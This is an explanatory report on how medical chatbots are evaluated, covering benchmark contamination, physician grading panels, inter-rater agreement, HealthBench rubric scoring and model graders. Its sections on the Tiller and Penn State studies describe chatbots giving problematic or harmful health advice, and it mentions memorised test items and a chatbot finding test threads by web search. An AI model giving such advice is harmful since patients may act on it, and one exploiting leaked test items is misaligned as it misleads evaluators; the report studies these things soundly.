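A model cannot have memorised a case first published after the cut-off date of its training data. If it scores lower on those cases than on older ones, contamination may have raised its score on the older cases. *LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built around this comparison.

LiveMedBench takes new cases every week from four online medical communities, two in English (iCliniq and the Student Doctor Network) and two in Chinese (DXY and Medlive). A thread must date from 2023 or later, consist only of text, and include a reply from a verified physician. Language models then turn the threads into test cases:

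- One model extracts the patient's story, the question and the physician's advice.
- A larger model checks whether the story has enough detail to answer the question, and compares the advice with guidelines and research. It throws out the case if the evidence contradicts any of the advice.
- A final check removes cases with details that were not in the original thread.

The rubric also comes from the physician's advice. For a stomach infection, an answer might gain points for naming norovirus as the likely cause and lose points for recommending antibiotics. GPT-4.1 grades the answers. The version described in the paper has 2,756 cases across 38 specialties and 16,702 criteria, or about six per case.

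Yan and colleagues tested 38 models. GPT-5.2 scored highest at 39.2%, followed by GPT-5.1 at 38.5% and Grok 4.1 at 28.3%. All the models date from January 2026 or earlier, so these results do not cover the leading systems of late 2026.

Of the 38 models, 32 (84%) scored lower on cases from after their own cut-off than on the full set. Where a developer had not disclosed the cut-off, the team used the model's release date. The largest fall was 3.99 points, for Kimi K2. Because the full set includes the later cases, these falls are smaller than the gaps between earlier and later cases. If a quarter of the cases came after a model's cut-off, a fall of 3.99 points from the full set would mean a gap of 5.3 points (3.99 ÷ 0.75).

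Yan and colleagues attribute the falls in scores to contamination and outdated knowledge, but they did not control for the difficulty of the cases, and later ones may be harder. The models did better in gastroenterology and emergency medicine than in dentistry and allergy, so a few months with more dental questions would lower most scores. The agreement among 32 models is also weaker evidence than it seems, because many of them answered the same recent cases, and one difficult batch could lower all their scores.

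A further experiment on cases from January 2026 suggests that outdated knowledge partly explains the lower scores on new cases. Six models all scored lower on these cases than on the full set, and all improved when they could look up medical sources. Qwen3-14B rose from 8.7% to 15.5%, matching its score on the full set, while GPT-5.2 gained only 0.3 points. Medical sources can supply missing facts but would not usually supply a forum thread that the model had memorised. However, Yan and colleagues report this experiment only for the new cases, and looking things up might have raised scores on the old ones just as much.

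An older model could serve as a control. GPT-4.1's training data ends in June 2024, so it includes neither the cases from late 2024 nor those from January 2026, and contamination cannot explain any fall in the model's score from the first set to the second. If GPT-4.1's score fell by four points and a newer model's fell by five, contamination could explain at most about one point of the newer model's fall.

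Differences in difficulty can change scores by much more than the falls in LiveMedBench. *ORQA* (2026), a test of professional knowledge outside medicine, found that 14 of 15 models did at least as well on questions based on material from after their cut-off as on earlier ones. GPT-5.2 scored 72.6% on the later questions and 51.0% on the earlier ones. Not having seen a question gives a model no advantage, so the later ones were probably easier for GPT-5.2, though the samples for the newest models were small and chance may have played a part. Differences in difficulty can therefore make a comparison by date hide contamination as well as exaggerate it.

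The cut-off also offers no protection when a chatbot can search the web. It may find the original thread during the test.

### Rewording the questions

Another approach is to reword the questions and see whether the model's score drops. It is difficult to do this without making the questions harder, a problem that also affected the seven versions in *ReMedQA*.

Lasik and colleagues altered Polish exam questions in several ways, such as replacing the right answer with "None of the answers is correct" or asking for every true statement instead of offering ready-made combinations. Qwen3.5-122B, the best of the 21 models they tested, scored 28.4 points lower on the altered exams in English and 31 points lower in Polish. They had found limited contamination with their quiz, and no more of it in the 2015 exams than in the 2026 ones, so the new format probably caused most of the drop. MediPhi, a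 small medical model, improved by 3.8 points on the Polish exams because it tended to choose "None of the answers is correct" whether or not it was true.

Lighter changes avoid this problem but may miss contamination. If the woman in the potassium question becomes a 71-year-old man, a model that has memorised the original will probably still choose spironolactone, and so will a model that understands the drugs. Changing the fact on which the answer depends reveals more. If the patient's potassium is 2.9 instead of 6.2, the answer becomes furosemide, and a model repeating the old answer will be wrong. A physician has to check each rewritten question, so this method is slow for a test of a thousand questions.

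### Private tests and public tests

The surest way to prevent contamination is to keep the questions secret. Nananukul and Kejriwal recommend that medical benchmarks keep some questions private, add new ones on a published schedule, and report separate scores for questions written after a model's training cut-off.

MedMCQA's organisers already keep the answers to the 6,150 official test questions private and score submissions themselves. But Singhal and colleagues, Nori and colleagues, and Nananukul and Kejriwal all used questions from the public development set. The 21.4% overlap with Med-PaLM 2's training data was in that public set, so keeping the test answers private did not protect the scores that people quote.

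Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in a test. The Med-Gemini team could identify faulty questions in MedQA because anyone can read them. Nananukul and Kejriwal had Claude Opus 5.5 audit the answer keys of 107 public questions that all twelve of their models had missed. It judged 65 of the keys wrong, outdated or ambiguous, and the researchers released the list so that clinicians could check its judgement. With a private test, outsiders could not tell whether a low score came from the model's mistakes or from errors in the answer key, or whether the questions suited one company's product. If the company that owns the test also sells one of the chatbots, readers have to trust that company's account of the result.

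Even a private test may not stay private, because most leading models run on their developers' computers. Testers have to send the questions to the developer and rely on it not to keep them for training.

LiveMedBench takes a middle course by publishing dated snapshots with the rubric for every case. Other researchers can repeat the grading and look for errors, but a snapshot from January 2026 may be in the training data of any model trained later. A benchmark could instead keep its questions private until it replaces them, and then publish them. Outsiders could then check the old results, though perhaps only after the tested models were no longer in use, and somebody would have to keep paying doctors to write new questions.

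## What do doctors' grades of chatbot answers measure?

Many health questions have no answer key. For example, a woman might ask a chatbot how to tell her father, who has early dementia and has just started taking sleeping tablets, that he should stop driving. A doctor can recognise a good reply, and can also notice when an otherwise sensible reply doesn't mention the tablets, which could be making his memory worse. Expert grading uses this ability by having doctors read and score the chatbot's answers. The scores are those doctors' opinions, so they depend on who the doctors are, what the researchers ask them to look for, and whether the doctors check the facts or go by what sounds right.

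### How a grading panel works

Researchers first collect questions from search engines, patient forums or volunteers, and which questions they choose can largely determine the result. *Patient Education in Bariatric Surgery*, a study of weight-loss surgery, used questions that chatbots could realistically be expected to answer correctly. Graders gave the top mark, for being accurate and comprehensive, to 76% of the 560 answers.

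In *Generative AI chatbots as sources of phimosis-related consumer health information* (Luo, Cao and Ding, 2026), two senior urologists scored 60 answers about phimosis, a tight foreskin. Two specialists in the right field may well be better judges than ten doctors from other fields, but when they disagree, there is no third opinion to settle it.

Most studies try to blind the graders by not telling them which system or person wrote each answer. For *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?*, the researchers also deleted giveaway phrases such as "I am an online chatbot". That may not be enough, because chatbots have a recognisable style. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a comparison of advice about medicines, three evaluators looked at 70 chatbot answers each and recognised 209 of the 210 as the work of AI. A grader who recognises the source may mark the answer up or down because of it.

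Doctors can score each answer separately, often from 1 to 5, or compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one, which is called pairwise comparison. Pairwise comparison removes the effect of differences in strictness. If a strict doctor would score two answers 2 and 3, and a lenient doctor would score them 4 and 5, both would choose the second. But their choice doesn't show that the answer is safe, because both answers could be dangerous.

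Finally, the researchers combine the scores. *Evolving Interactive Diagnostic Agents in a Virtual Clinical Environment* (2025) had three senior physicians judge each item, then used the majority answer for yes-or-no questions and the median, or middle value, for counts. If each doctor independently spots 80% of faulty answers, a majority of three will spot about 90%. But combining scores this way can also discard the most useful opinion. Suppose two family doctors give an answer 5 out of 5, while a kidney specialist gives it 1 because the drug it recommends would harm many of the people likely to ask. The median is 5 and the mean is 3.7, and neither shows that one grader thought the advice was dangerous.

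### When two doctors agree on 90% of answers

Inter-rater agreement is how often graders give an answer the same score, or how close their scores are. The simplest measure is the percentage of answers on which they agree, but this can be high by chance when nearly all the answers are good. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, and is 0 when graders agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree.

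Suppose two doctors each read the same 100 chatbot answers and mark them acceptable or unacceptable.

| | Doctor B: acceptable | Doctor B: unacceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor A: acceptable | 89 | 5 | 94 |
| Doctor A: unacceptable | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Total | 94 | 6 | 100 |

The two doctors agree on 90 of the 100 answers, accepting 89 and rejecting 1. But each doctor accepts 94% of the answers, and two doctors who accepted 94% at random would agree on 88.72% on average. They would both accept 88.36% (0.94 × 0.94) and both reject 0.36% (0.06 × 0.06).

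Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most that was possible beyond chance:

(0.90 − 0.8872) ÷ (1 − 0.8872) = 0.11

If the doctors had instead both accepted 45 answers, both rejected 45 and disagreed on the other 10, they would still have agreed on 90%. Chance agreement would have been only 50%, and kappa would have been 0.80.

The 0.11 reflects a real disagreement, even though the doctors agreed on nine answers out of ten. Each doctor would report that 6% of the answers were unacceptable, but of the 11 answers that at least one of them rejected, they both rejected only one. That is poor agreement for anyone who wants to find the dangerous advice. Readers can see this if a study prints the full table, but not if it reports only kappa. Kappa also has more than one version. One that fixes chance agreement on a yes-or-no question at 50% gives 0.80 for the table above.

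In *Using ChatGPT to evaluate cancer myths and misconceptions*, an early test of ChatGPT on 13 common questions, reviewers agreed on accuracy 96.9% of the time, but kappa was −0.03. Kappa falls slightly below zero when two reviewers each reject a few answers but never the same ones.

Precise criteria seem to help reviewers agree. In *A comparative evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented advice*, five reviewers graded 300 answers about nerve pain in diabetes using predefined criteria, including six points from treatment guidelines for each question. Their agreement on safety was high, with a kappa of 0.874. High agreement does not prove that the reviewers were right, since doctors who learned the same outdated advice will agree about it.

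### ChatGPT and the doctors on Reddit

In 2023 Ayers, Poliak and colleagues published a widely reported comparison in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. They took 195 patient questions that doctors had answered on a Reddit forum and put them to ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5. Health professionals compared the two replies to each question and rated them for quality and empathy. According to Harvard Health's *Can AI answer medical questions better than your doctor?*, they preferred ChatGPT's reply nearly 80% of the time. They rated 78% of ChatGPT's replies good or very good in quality, compared with 22% of the doctors', and 45% empathetic or very empathetic, compared with 4.6% of the doctors'.

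ChatGPT's replies averaged 211 words and the doctors' averaged 52. A reply four times as long has room to explain the likely cause, list the warning signs and express sympathy, and a grader scoring "quality" will probably reward all of it. The extra material might help a patient, but it does not show that ChatGPT knew more medicine. One way to separate the effect of length from that of medical knowledge is to keep the replies the same length. Nov, Singh and Mann (2023) tried to do this in *Putting ChatGPT's Medical Advice to the (Turing) Test* by asking ChatGPT to use about as many words as the human reply. Longer replies do not always get better grades, however. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, the doctors' typical answer had 77 words and ChatGPT's had 186, but the doctors' answers were rated higher.

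Tone also affects the grades. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* describes a repeat of the Reddit comparison with a large group of online participants, who also preferred the chatbot. When the researchers coded the wording of the replies, they found that the chatbot's contained more validation, more praise for seeking help and more encouragement to follow up, and seemed less hurried. Participants also gave higher empathy scores to replies they believed came from a physician, whoever the real author was, and the highest scores to chatbot replies that the researchers had attributed to a physician. Empathy scores therefore depend partly on who raters think wrote the reply, which is a good reason for blinding.

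The doctors on Reddit were easy to outperform because they were answering strangers on a public forum, with no medical records and no duty to follow up. A doctor there may reasonably write "get this looked at today" and stop. *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* reports a newer comparison of the same kind. Assessors rated replies by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Reddit replies tagged as coming from physicians, on ten qualities. More than 90% of the ratings were favourable on nine of the ten qualities for Gemini and on seven for GPT-5. For the physician-tagged replies, at least 45% of the ratings were unfavourable on nine of the ten. A model can easily outscore replies like these and still do much worse than the same doctors would in a clinic.

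The 2023 study was not set up to check facts. Harvard Health points out that the study's design could not show whether ChatGPT's information was accurate or would improve anyone's health. A fluent reply with a wrong dose could have scored well on both scales.

### Med-PaLM 2 and physicians with time to write

Google's comparison from the same year gave the doctors a fairer chance. Singhal and colleagues used 1,066 consumer health questions from three existing collections. The physicians who wrote the human answers had no time limit and could consult reference works. The researchers told them to write for a layperson with average reading comprehension.

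The graders came from a pool of 15 physicians in the United States, Britain and India. Three of them had written some of the physicians' answers, so the researchers didn't let them grade their own and left eight to ten weeks between writing and grading. The graders compared pairs of answers on nine qualities and preferred Med-PaLM 2's answers to the physicians' on eight. For example, they judged that Med-PaLM 2's answer better reflected medical consensus 72.9% of the time. The physicians' answers did better on the ninth quality, avoiding inaccurate or irrelevant information.

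That exception fits Med-PaLM 2's tendency to write longer answers than the physicians did. A longer answer is less likely to leave something out and more likely to include something wrong or irrelevant. In a separate exercise, the graders scored answers to 140 of the questions one at a time. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was above 0.8 on ten of twelve criteria. They agreed less, though still well, on whether an answer missed important content and whether it contained unnecessary information. Both judgments depend on how much a reader should be told, which is partly a matter of taste.

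Med-PaLM 2 was also trained on examples from the same three collections. There were only 64, but the developers weighted them to make up a quarter of the final training mix. The physicians had no such examples, only a description of the reader. They also had no particular patient or setting in mind, and couldn't ask follow-up questions when a question was vague, as doctors normally do.

Graders in this study assessed accuracy, unlike those in the Reddit study. But their view of medical consensus is still an opinion, and their preference for one answer over another doesn't show how often the preferred answer was wrong. Med-PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5 are also long out of date, so both studies are mainly useful as lessons in study design.

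### Why half of the answers were "problematic"

A study by Tiller and colleagues, published in *BMJ Open* in April 2026, went to the other extreme and used questions that chatbots were likely to get wrong. In February 2025 the researchers put 50 questions to each of five chatbots: ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. There were ten questions each on cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance, all subjects with a lot of misinformation, and the researchers worded them to push the chatbots towards bad advice. Cha gives two examples in *Medical advice from AI chatbots under microscope in study*: whether 5G causes cancer, and how much raw milk to drink for health benefits, which presupposes that there are some.

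Two experts in each subject rated the 250 answers. Patient Safety Learning's *Generative artificial intelligence driven chatbots and medical misinformation* (2026) reports that 30% were somewhat problematic and 19.6% highly problematic, for a total of 124 answers (49.6%). BMJ Group's press release, *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, defines a problematic answer as one that could plausibly lead a lay person to ineffective treatment, or to harm if they followed it without professional guidance.

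The 49.6% is a fair estimate of how often these chatbots gave problematic answers to loaded questions on these five subjects in early 2025. It is not the share of all health answers that are problematic, because people also ask ordinary questions, such as those about sore throats and blood test results. Suppose half of the answers to loaded questions are problematic, but only 10% of the answers to everything else. If one health question in 20 is loaded, 12% of all answers are problematic (0.05 × 50 + 0.95 × 10). If one in five is loaded, 18% are. Tiller and colleagues did not measure how common loaded questions are, and they acknowledge that their approach may have overstated the problem. They also did not measure harm, since whether an answer "could plausibly" lead to harm is a judgement, and nobody observed what readers did.

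The format of the questions also had a large effect. Of the 49 highly problematic answers, 40 came from open-ended prompts, which typically asked for a list. If each item has a 5% chance of being bad advice, a list of ten has about a 40% chance of containing at least one bad item, and a grader who scores the whole answer may mark it as problematic because of that one. The error still matters, because a patient might act on it, but the percentage of problematic answers depends on how much text each answer contains.

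The study is useful for finding the chatbots' weaknesses. They did better on vaccines and cancer than on stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance, and only two of their 250 responses were refusals, both from Meta AI. The study is much less useful for ranking the five chatbots, because the overall differences between them were not statistically significant.

Some published accounts get the numbers wrong. The press release says that 29 of Grok's 50 answers (58%) were highly problematic. That would leave only 20 such answers among the other four chatbots combined, which is hard to reconcile with a finding of no significant difference in quality. ScienceAlert reports that 58% of Grok's answers were problematic of either kind, compared with 52% of ChatGPT's, which fits the totals much better. Cha's article describes one in five of the wrong answers as dangerous, but the correct figure is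 one in five of all answers, or about 40% of the problematic ones.

The best comparison of chatbots' answers to patients' own requests for medical advice is a study by Draelos and colleagues, reported here as cited in *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information*. The share of problematic answers ranged from 21.6% for Claude to 43.2% for Llama, and the share of unsafe ones from 5% for Claude to 13% for Llama and GPT-4o. The shares of problematic answers are lower than the 49.6% found with more hostile questions, as one would expect, though the two teams may have defined "problematic" differently.

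### The 76% in the news

Several news items in 2026 reported new figures for chatbot accuracy that came from older tests. Houston's June column, *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?* (2026), repeats the finding from Tiller's study that a fifth of chatbot answers were "highly problematic". Weaver's *Here's how often AI 'doctors' get things wrong, according to human experts* (June 2026) and Yesil's *Large Language Models Fail One in Four Medical Queries* (October 2026) both report on the same Penn State experiment.

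*Dr. GPT Will See You Now, but Should It?* (Mingole, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) describes that experiment, a week-long competition in autumn 2024. The 34 participants, most of them students, put real or imagined health problems to a chatbot of their choice and submitted 212 answers. Of these, 140 came from Gemini 1.5 Pro, 40 from GPT-3.5, 26 from GPT-4o and six from Llama3-8b. Nine board-certified physicians then rated the answers, and 76.2% counted as accurate.

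The physicians rated each answer's validity from 0 to 5, and the researchers counted a 3, labelled "average", as accurate. By that standard 76% of the answers were accurate, but the figure would fall to 56% if only a 4 or 5 counted. The harm ratings are more worrying, because at least 9% of the answers counted as both accurate and harmful. About 33% scored 3 or more for harm, while only 24% scored below 3 for validity.

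Each answer also had only one grader, so inter-rater agreement can't be calculated, and a low rating could reflect either a weak answer or a strict grader. The answers on internal medicine got some of the lowest ratings. Mingole and colleagues suggest that this may be because most of the panel were internal medicine physicians, who judged their own field more severely. If they are right, the ratings in other fields may be too high, since a doctor can easily miss a mistake about a skin disease that a dermatologist would spot.

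The competition may have skewed the sample, since it offered $1,000 for the best-rated entry and $1,000 for the most harmful. Penn State's *Calling Doctor GPT* describes the chatbots' error rate as roughly double that of human physicians, but no doctors answered the same questions, so the physicians' rate must come from another source.

The Penn State study is still a reasonable small test of how chatbots from 2024 handled questions that ordinary people wrote, but it can't support Yesil's conclusion, two years later, that "current models" are unsuited to giving clinical advice. Even for the older models, measured accuracy depends heavily on the test. At Penn State, GPT-4o was accurate in 22 of its 26 answers (84.6%). In a study described in the University of Waterloo's *AI’s medical diagnostic skills still need a check-up*, researchers turned almost 100 licensing exam questions into open-ended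 ones, and medical students judged only 37% of GPT-4o's answers correct. The questions, the graders and the standard for a correct answer all differed, so it is impossible to tell which caused the gap.

### Newer models and fluent answers

Most panels that have graded more recent models are small. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* covers 44 answers about a wrist injury, 11 from each chatbot. Graders found an inaccurate or misleading statement in four answers each from Gemini 3.5 Flash and Copilot, but in none from ChatGPT 5.5 or Perplexity. They judged none of the 44 potentially harmful. However, a chatbot with no errors in 11 answers could still have a true error rate as high as 28%, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval.

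Other panels grade qualities other than accuracy, often using scoring forms for patient leaflets, such as DISCERN, which rates the quality of written information about treatments. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Quality and Readability of Four AI Chatbots Answering Search-Derived Patient Questions*, warn that differences in such scores do not show that one chatbot is more factually accurate. They add that DISCERN suited their test poorly because most of the questions were not about treatment.

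*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) compared doctors' ratings of chatbot answers with lay people's. The researchers collected answers from GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 30 posts from a Reddit medical forum. Five doctors and ten lay people rated the answers without knowing which model wrote them. The lay people liked all three models about equally. The doctors saw clear differences, and rated GPT-5 highest for accuracy, completeness and conveying the right degree of urgency. Lay people found GPT-5's answers harder to understand the more accurate and complete the doctors rated them.

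So doctors do notice things that patients miss, but there are reasons to be cautious about this ranking. The researchers limited Claude's answers to 300 tokens, or a little over 200 words, and describe no such limit for the other two chatbots. This may have lowered Claude's marks for completeness. The five doctors included specialists in radiology and anaesthetics, who do not usually answer questions like these. The doctors agreed only moderately, even on a measure that gives the reliability of their average score, which is higher than the reliability of one doctor's scores. For example, if one doctor's scores have a reliability of 0.30 out of 1, the average of five such doctors' scores has a reliability of 0.68.

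The doctors also flagged almost no invented facts, with one flag in 150 ratings for Claude and none for the other two models. The models may rarely have made anything up, or the doctors, reading 90 confident and well-organised answers, may not have looked up every claim. Researchers could test this by planting known errors in some of the answers. If a panel caught only 12 of 20 planted errors, it would probably be missing a similar share of the real ones, and a measured error rate of 6% would mean a true rate of about 10%.

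## Can another model do the grading?

A panel of five doctors can grade 90 chatbot answers, but a large benchmark produces thousands of answers each time a company releases a new model. Many researchers therefore use a model grader, which returns a score or a verdict for each answer. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 healthcare studies that used model graders and found that OpenAI's models were the most common choice. The graders' agreement with human experts was often moderate to strong but varied a good deal from task to task.

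### How HealthBench scores an answer

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, consists of 5,000 conversations between a model and a patient or clinician. Each ends with a message from the user, and the model being tested writes the next reply. OpenAI produced the conversations partly with language models and partly by having people try to make a model fail. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries helped build the test.

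Those physicians wrote a separate rubric for each conversation, 48,562 criteria in all, with a median of 11 per conversation according to *ClinConsensus* (2026). Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and the negative ones describe things a good answer should avoid. The grader, GPT-4.1, reads the conversation with one criterion at a time and decides only whether the reply meets it, without seeing how many points are at stake. The score for the conversation is then:

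score = points for all the criteria met, including negative ones ÷ total of the positive points available

The woman from the previous section asks how to tell her father, who has early dementia and has just started taking sleeping tablets, that he should stop driving. An invented reply suggests raising the subject at a calm moment, explains that the tablets can affect his memory and reactions, and proposes lifts and taxis. It also says that short drives on familiar roads should be fine for now. The rubric below is also invented.

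| Criterion | Points | Met? | Points earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests a considerate way to start the conversation | +6 | Yes | 6 |
| Explains that sleeping tablets can affect memory and driving | +8 | Yes | 8 |
| Suggests a driving assessment | +5 | No | 0 |
| Suggests other ways for him to get around | +3 | Yes | 3 |
| Says that he can safely make short drives for now | −7 | Yes | −7 |
| Uses medical terms without explaining them | −2 | No | 0 |

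The reply earns 10 of 22 possible points, or 45%. If the grader missed the one sentence about short drives, the score would be 17 of 22, or 77%, so the grader has to read closely.

Good advice can also outweigh dangerous advice in the score. If the same reply had suggested a driving assessment, it would have scored 15 out of 22, or 68%. A safer reply that said nothing about short drives and met every positive criterion except the one about the tablets would have scored 14 out of 22, or 64%.

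The formula favours thorough answers because a longer reply has more chances to meet positive criteria. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the guide to an open-source version of the test, lists 39% of the criteria under completeness and 33% under accuracy.

### How often the grader agrees with physicians

OpenAI compared GPT-4.1's grading with physicians' grading on 34 criteria that apply to many conversations. Borgohain and Mariathas reanalysed these data in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026). The data contain 60,896 verdicts from 186 physicians, and in most cases two physicians judged the same reply against the same criterion.

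The physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met, so a grader that always answered "met" would be right about 77% of the time. OpenAI therefore used a stricter measure called macro F1, which averages two scores, one for how well the grader identifies criteria that were met and one for how well it identifies those that were not. The grader that always answered "met" would score 0.87 on the first and zero on the second, for an average of about 0.44, while a perfect grader would average 1.

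GPT-4.1 scored 0.71 overall for agreement with physicians. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that across the benchmark's seven themes, such as emergencies and uncertainty, agreement scores ranged from 0.57 to 0.71 between model graders and physicians, and from 0.57 to 0.73 among physicians. So GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another.

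That is a fairly low bar, because the physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Two physicians who each marked a random 77% of criteria as met would disagree in about 35% (2 × 0.77 × 0.23). The physicians' kappa was therefore roughly 0.36, far below the 0.8 or more that the Med-PaLM 2 graders reached on most of their criteria.

Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences in strictness between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Missing or ambiguous information mattered more. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the conversation left out something important or was ambiguously worded, but in only 13.4% of cases where the medical evidence was uncertain, almost the same as when there was no uncertainty. Clearer conversations would therefore help, but only somewhat, because missing or ambiguous information accounted for about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

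A grader can misjudge some criteria and still rank chatbots correctly. Suppose two chatbots really meet 70% and 60% of the criteria, and the grader gets a random 15% of its verdicts wrong. Their measured scores would be 64% and 57%, which keeps the order the same but shrinks the gap from ten points to seven. With nearly 50,000 verdicts for each model, random errors mostly cancel out, but adding more questions does not remove errors that consistently favour one chatbot.

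### Scores from 2025 and 2026

In 2025 OpenAI reported HealthBench scores of 32.0% for GPT-4o, 41.8% for o1 and 59.8% for o3. Physicians who wrote replies without AI scored 13%. Those who could start from the replies of OpenAI's April 2025 models scored 48%, compared with 49% for the models alone. Physicians could score 13% without giving bad advice, because the rubrics list many points and a short, sensible reply earns nothing for those it omits.

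Inspect Evals reran the test with a weaker grader, GPT-4o mini. GPT-3.5 rose from 16% to 22%, GPT-4o stayed at 32%, and o3 fell from 60% to 50.5%. The scores moved closer together, as they would if the grader made random errors. On HealthBench Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult conversations, Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from 2% to 20.5% and o1 from 8% to 18%, which reversed their order. Except for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, each new score comes from only 250 conversations, so the 2.5-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o1 could easily be chance, but a rise from 2% to 20.5% is much too large for that. A HealthBench score therefore means little unless you know which model graded it.

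OpenAI released a harder version, HealthBench Professional, in April 2026. It has 525 cases in which clinicians ask for help with consultations, documentation or research, and *InclusionMed* (2026) describes its score as adjusted for the length of the answer, which reduces the advantage of writing more. About a third of the cases come from doctors who were deliberately looking for weaknesses in the models. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* gives these results:

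| Who or what wrote the answers | Score | Difference from physicians |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 | +15.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 | +4.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 | +3.3 |
| GPT-5 | 46.2 | +2.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 45.9 | +2.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 | +0.1 |
| Physicians | 43.7 | 0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.1 | −7.6 |

The physicians had web access and unlimited time. If scores vary from case to case about as much as they did in the Inspect Evals reruns, each overall score has a margin of error of nearly three points. The four models between 45.9 and 48.1 would then be effectively tied, and only the clinicians' product and Grok would clearly differ from them. The product scored 11 points higher than the same model without the clinical workspace, probably partly because it searches medical sources, but The Decoder notes that the cause is unclear.

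Before the same product launched, doctors tried it in 6,924 conversations from their everyday work and rated 99.6% of the responses, all but about 28, safe and accurate. It scored only 59.0 on HealthBench Professional because that test has many deliberately hard cases and deducts points for every omission, while the doctors only had to judge whether each answer was acceptable.

These scores are from spring 2026, and all the models have successors. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 Instant, which free users got in May, performs about as well as the company's frontier models on a combination of health tests that includes HealthBench Professional.

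### Three graders, the same answers

*Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues, September 2026) is the most thorough comparison of model graders with doctors. Its dataset, GRAND-ROUNDS, contains 9,217 scores from seven earlier studies in which 11 physicians graded answers written by 160 clinicians and nine AI models. Eight language models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, then graded the same answers with the same rubrics.

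The table shows how often each grader's score was close to the physicians' score. Close means within one point on a five-point scale for the first and last tasks, and within 10% of the maximum score for the others. The right-hand column shows how often physicians' scores were that close to one another, for answers that at least two of them scored.

| Task | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | Physicians |
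|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult published cases: list the likely diagnoses | 87% | 83% | 74% | 92% |
| "Landmark" cases: explain the diagnostic reasoning | 30% | 68% | 28% | 67% |
| "Grey Matters" cases: decide on treatment and tests | 71% | 80% | 84% | 95% |
| Write up a consultation | 75% | 78% | 82% | 77% |
| Emergency department patients: list the likely diagnoses | 87% | 86% | 91% | 88% |

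All three models did about as well as the physicians on the last two tasks. On the other three tasks, only Gemini matched the physicians, and only on the Landmark cases. GPT-5 and Claude came close to the physicians' score on those cases less than a third of the time.

The models also gave different scores to the same answers. On the Landmark cases, Gemini gave an average score of 74%, GPT-5 59% and Claude 57%, a difference of 17 points between the highest and lowest. The physicians' average was 74%. If one paper used Gemini to grade a chatbot and another used Claude to grade a rival, the rival could be ten points better and still score seven points lower.

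Readers cannot correct for this by treating one model as strict and another as lenient, because the same model can be stricter than physicians on some cases and more lenient on others. On the difficult published cases, Claude gave the lowest scores of the three, averaging 71% against the physicians' 88%. On the emergency department patients, it scored higher than the physicians, at 82% against 78%. The 17-point difference rests on answers to only four Landmark cases, so it might shrink with a larger set. But there was also a nine-point difference on the published cases, where Buckley and colleagues had 669 scored answers.

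### A small grader trained on doctors' scores

Buckley and colleagues then trained their own grader, PrecepTron. They started with Qwen3-32B, an open model small enough to run on a single high-end graphics card, and showed it answers along with the physicians' scores for them. The training adjusted a small set of added weights and left the original weights unchanged. They trained it separately for each rubric, using 2 to 46 cases per task, and tested the result on cases it had not seen.

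Most of the answers had high scores, so a model could do well in training by giving high marks to everything. To prevent this, the researchers repeated the rarer low-scoring examples until the mix was more even. Without this step, the grader of consultation notes came close to the physicians' score about as often, but its kappa fell from 0.72 to 0.51, which means it was much worse at telling good notes from bad ones.

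Training raised the model's agreement with the physicians on all five tasks, by 4 to 15 percentage points. On the Landmark cases, agreement rose from 46% to 61% after training on 93 scored answers to just two cases. PrecepTron's agreement with physicians matched or exceeded the agreement between physicians on three tasks, but was lower on the Landmark cases (61% against 67%) and on treatment decisions (80% against 95%). Putting a few scored examples into the prompt, a cheaper method, did not work reliably and lowered agreement on the consultation notes from 76% to 67%.

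As a further test, the researchers used PrecepTron to regrade the answers from five well-known studies, leaving out the cases it had trained on. It reproduced the main finding of each one:

- GPT-4 often included the right diagnosis for difficult published cases.
- A chatbot and attending physicians came out in the same order when graded on written clinical reasoning.
- GPT-4 did as well as or better than doctors who used conventional resources, in one study of diagnosis and another of treatment decisions.
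- OpenAI's o1 did about as well as hospital physicians on emergency department patients, and accuracy rose as more information came in.

This is good evidence that a small model can learn a panel's standards and apply them to new answers, but it does not confirm the original findings. PrecepTron learned from scores given by the studies' own physicians, so if those physicians were too impressed by fluent writing, it learned the same bias. Buckley and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a hospital could make use of it by training one version on generalists' scores and another on specialists' scores, then checking whether a published result depends on who did the grading.

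### Full marks from forty words

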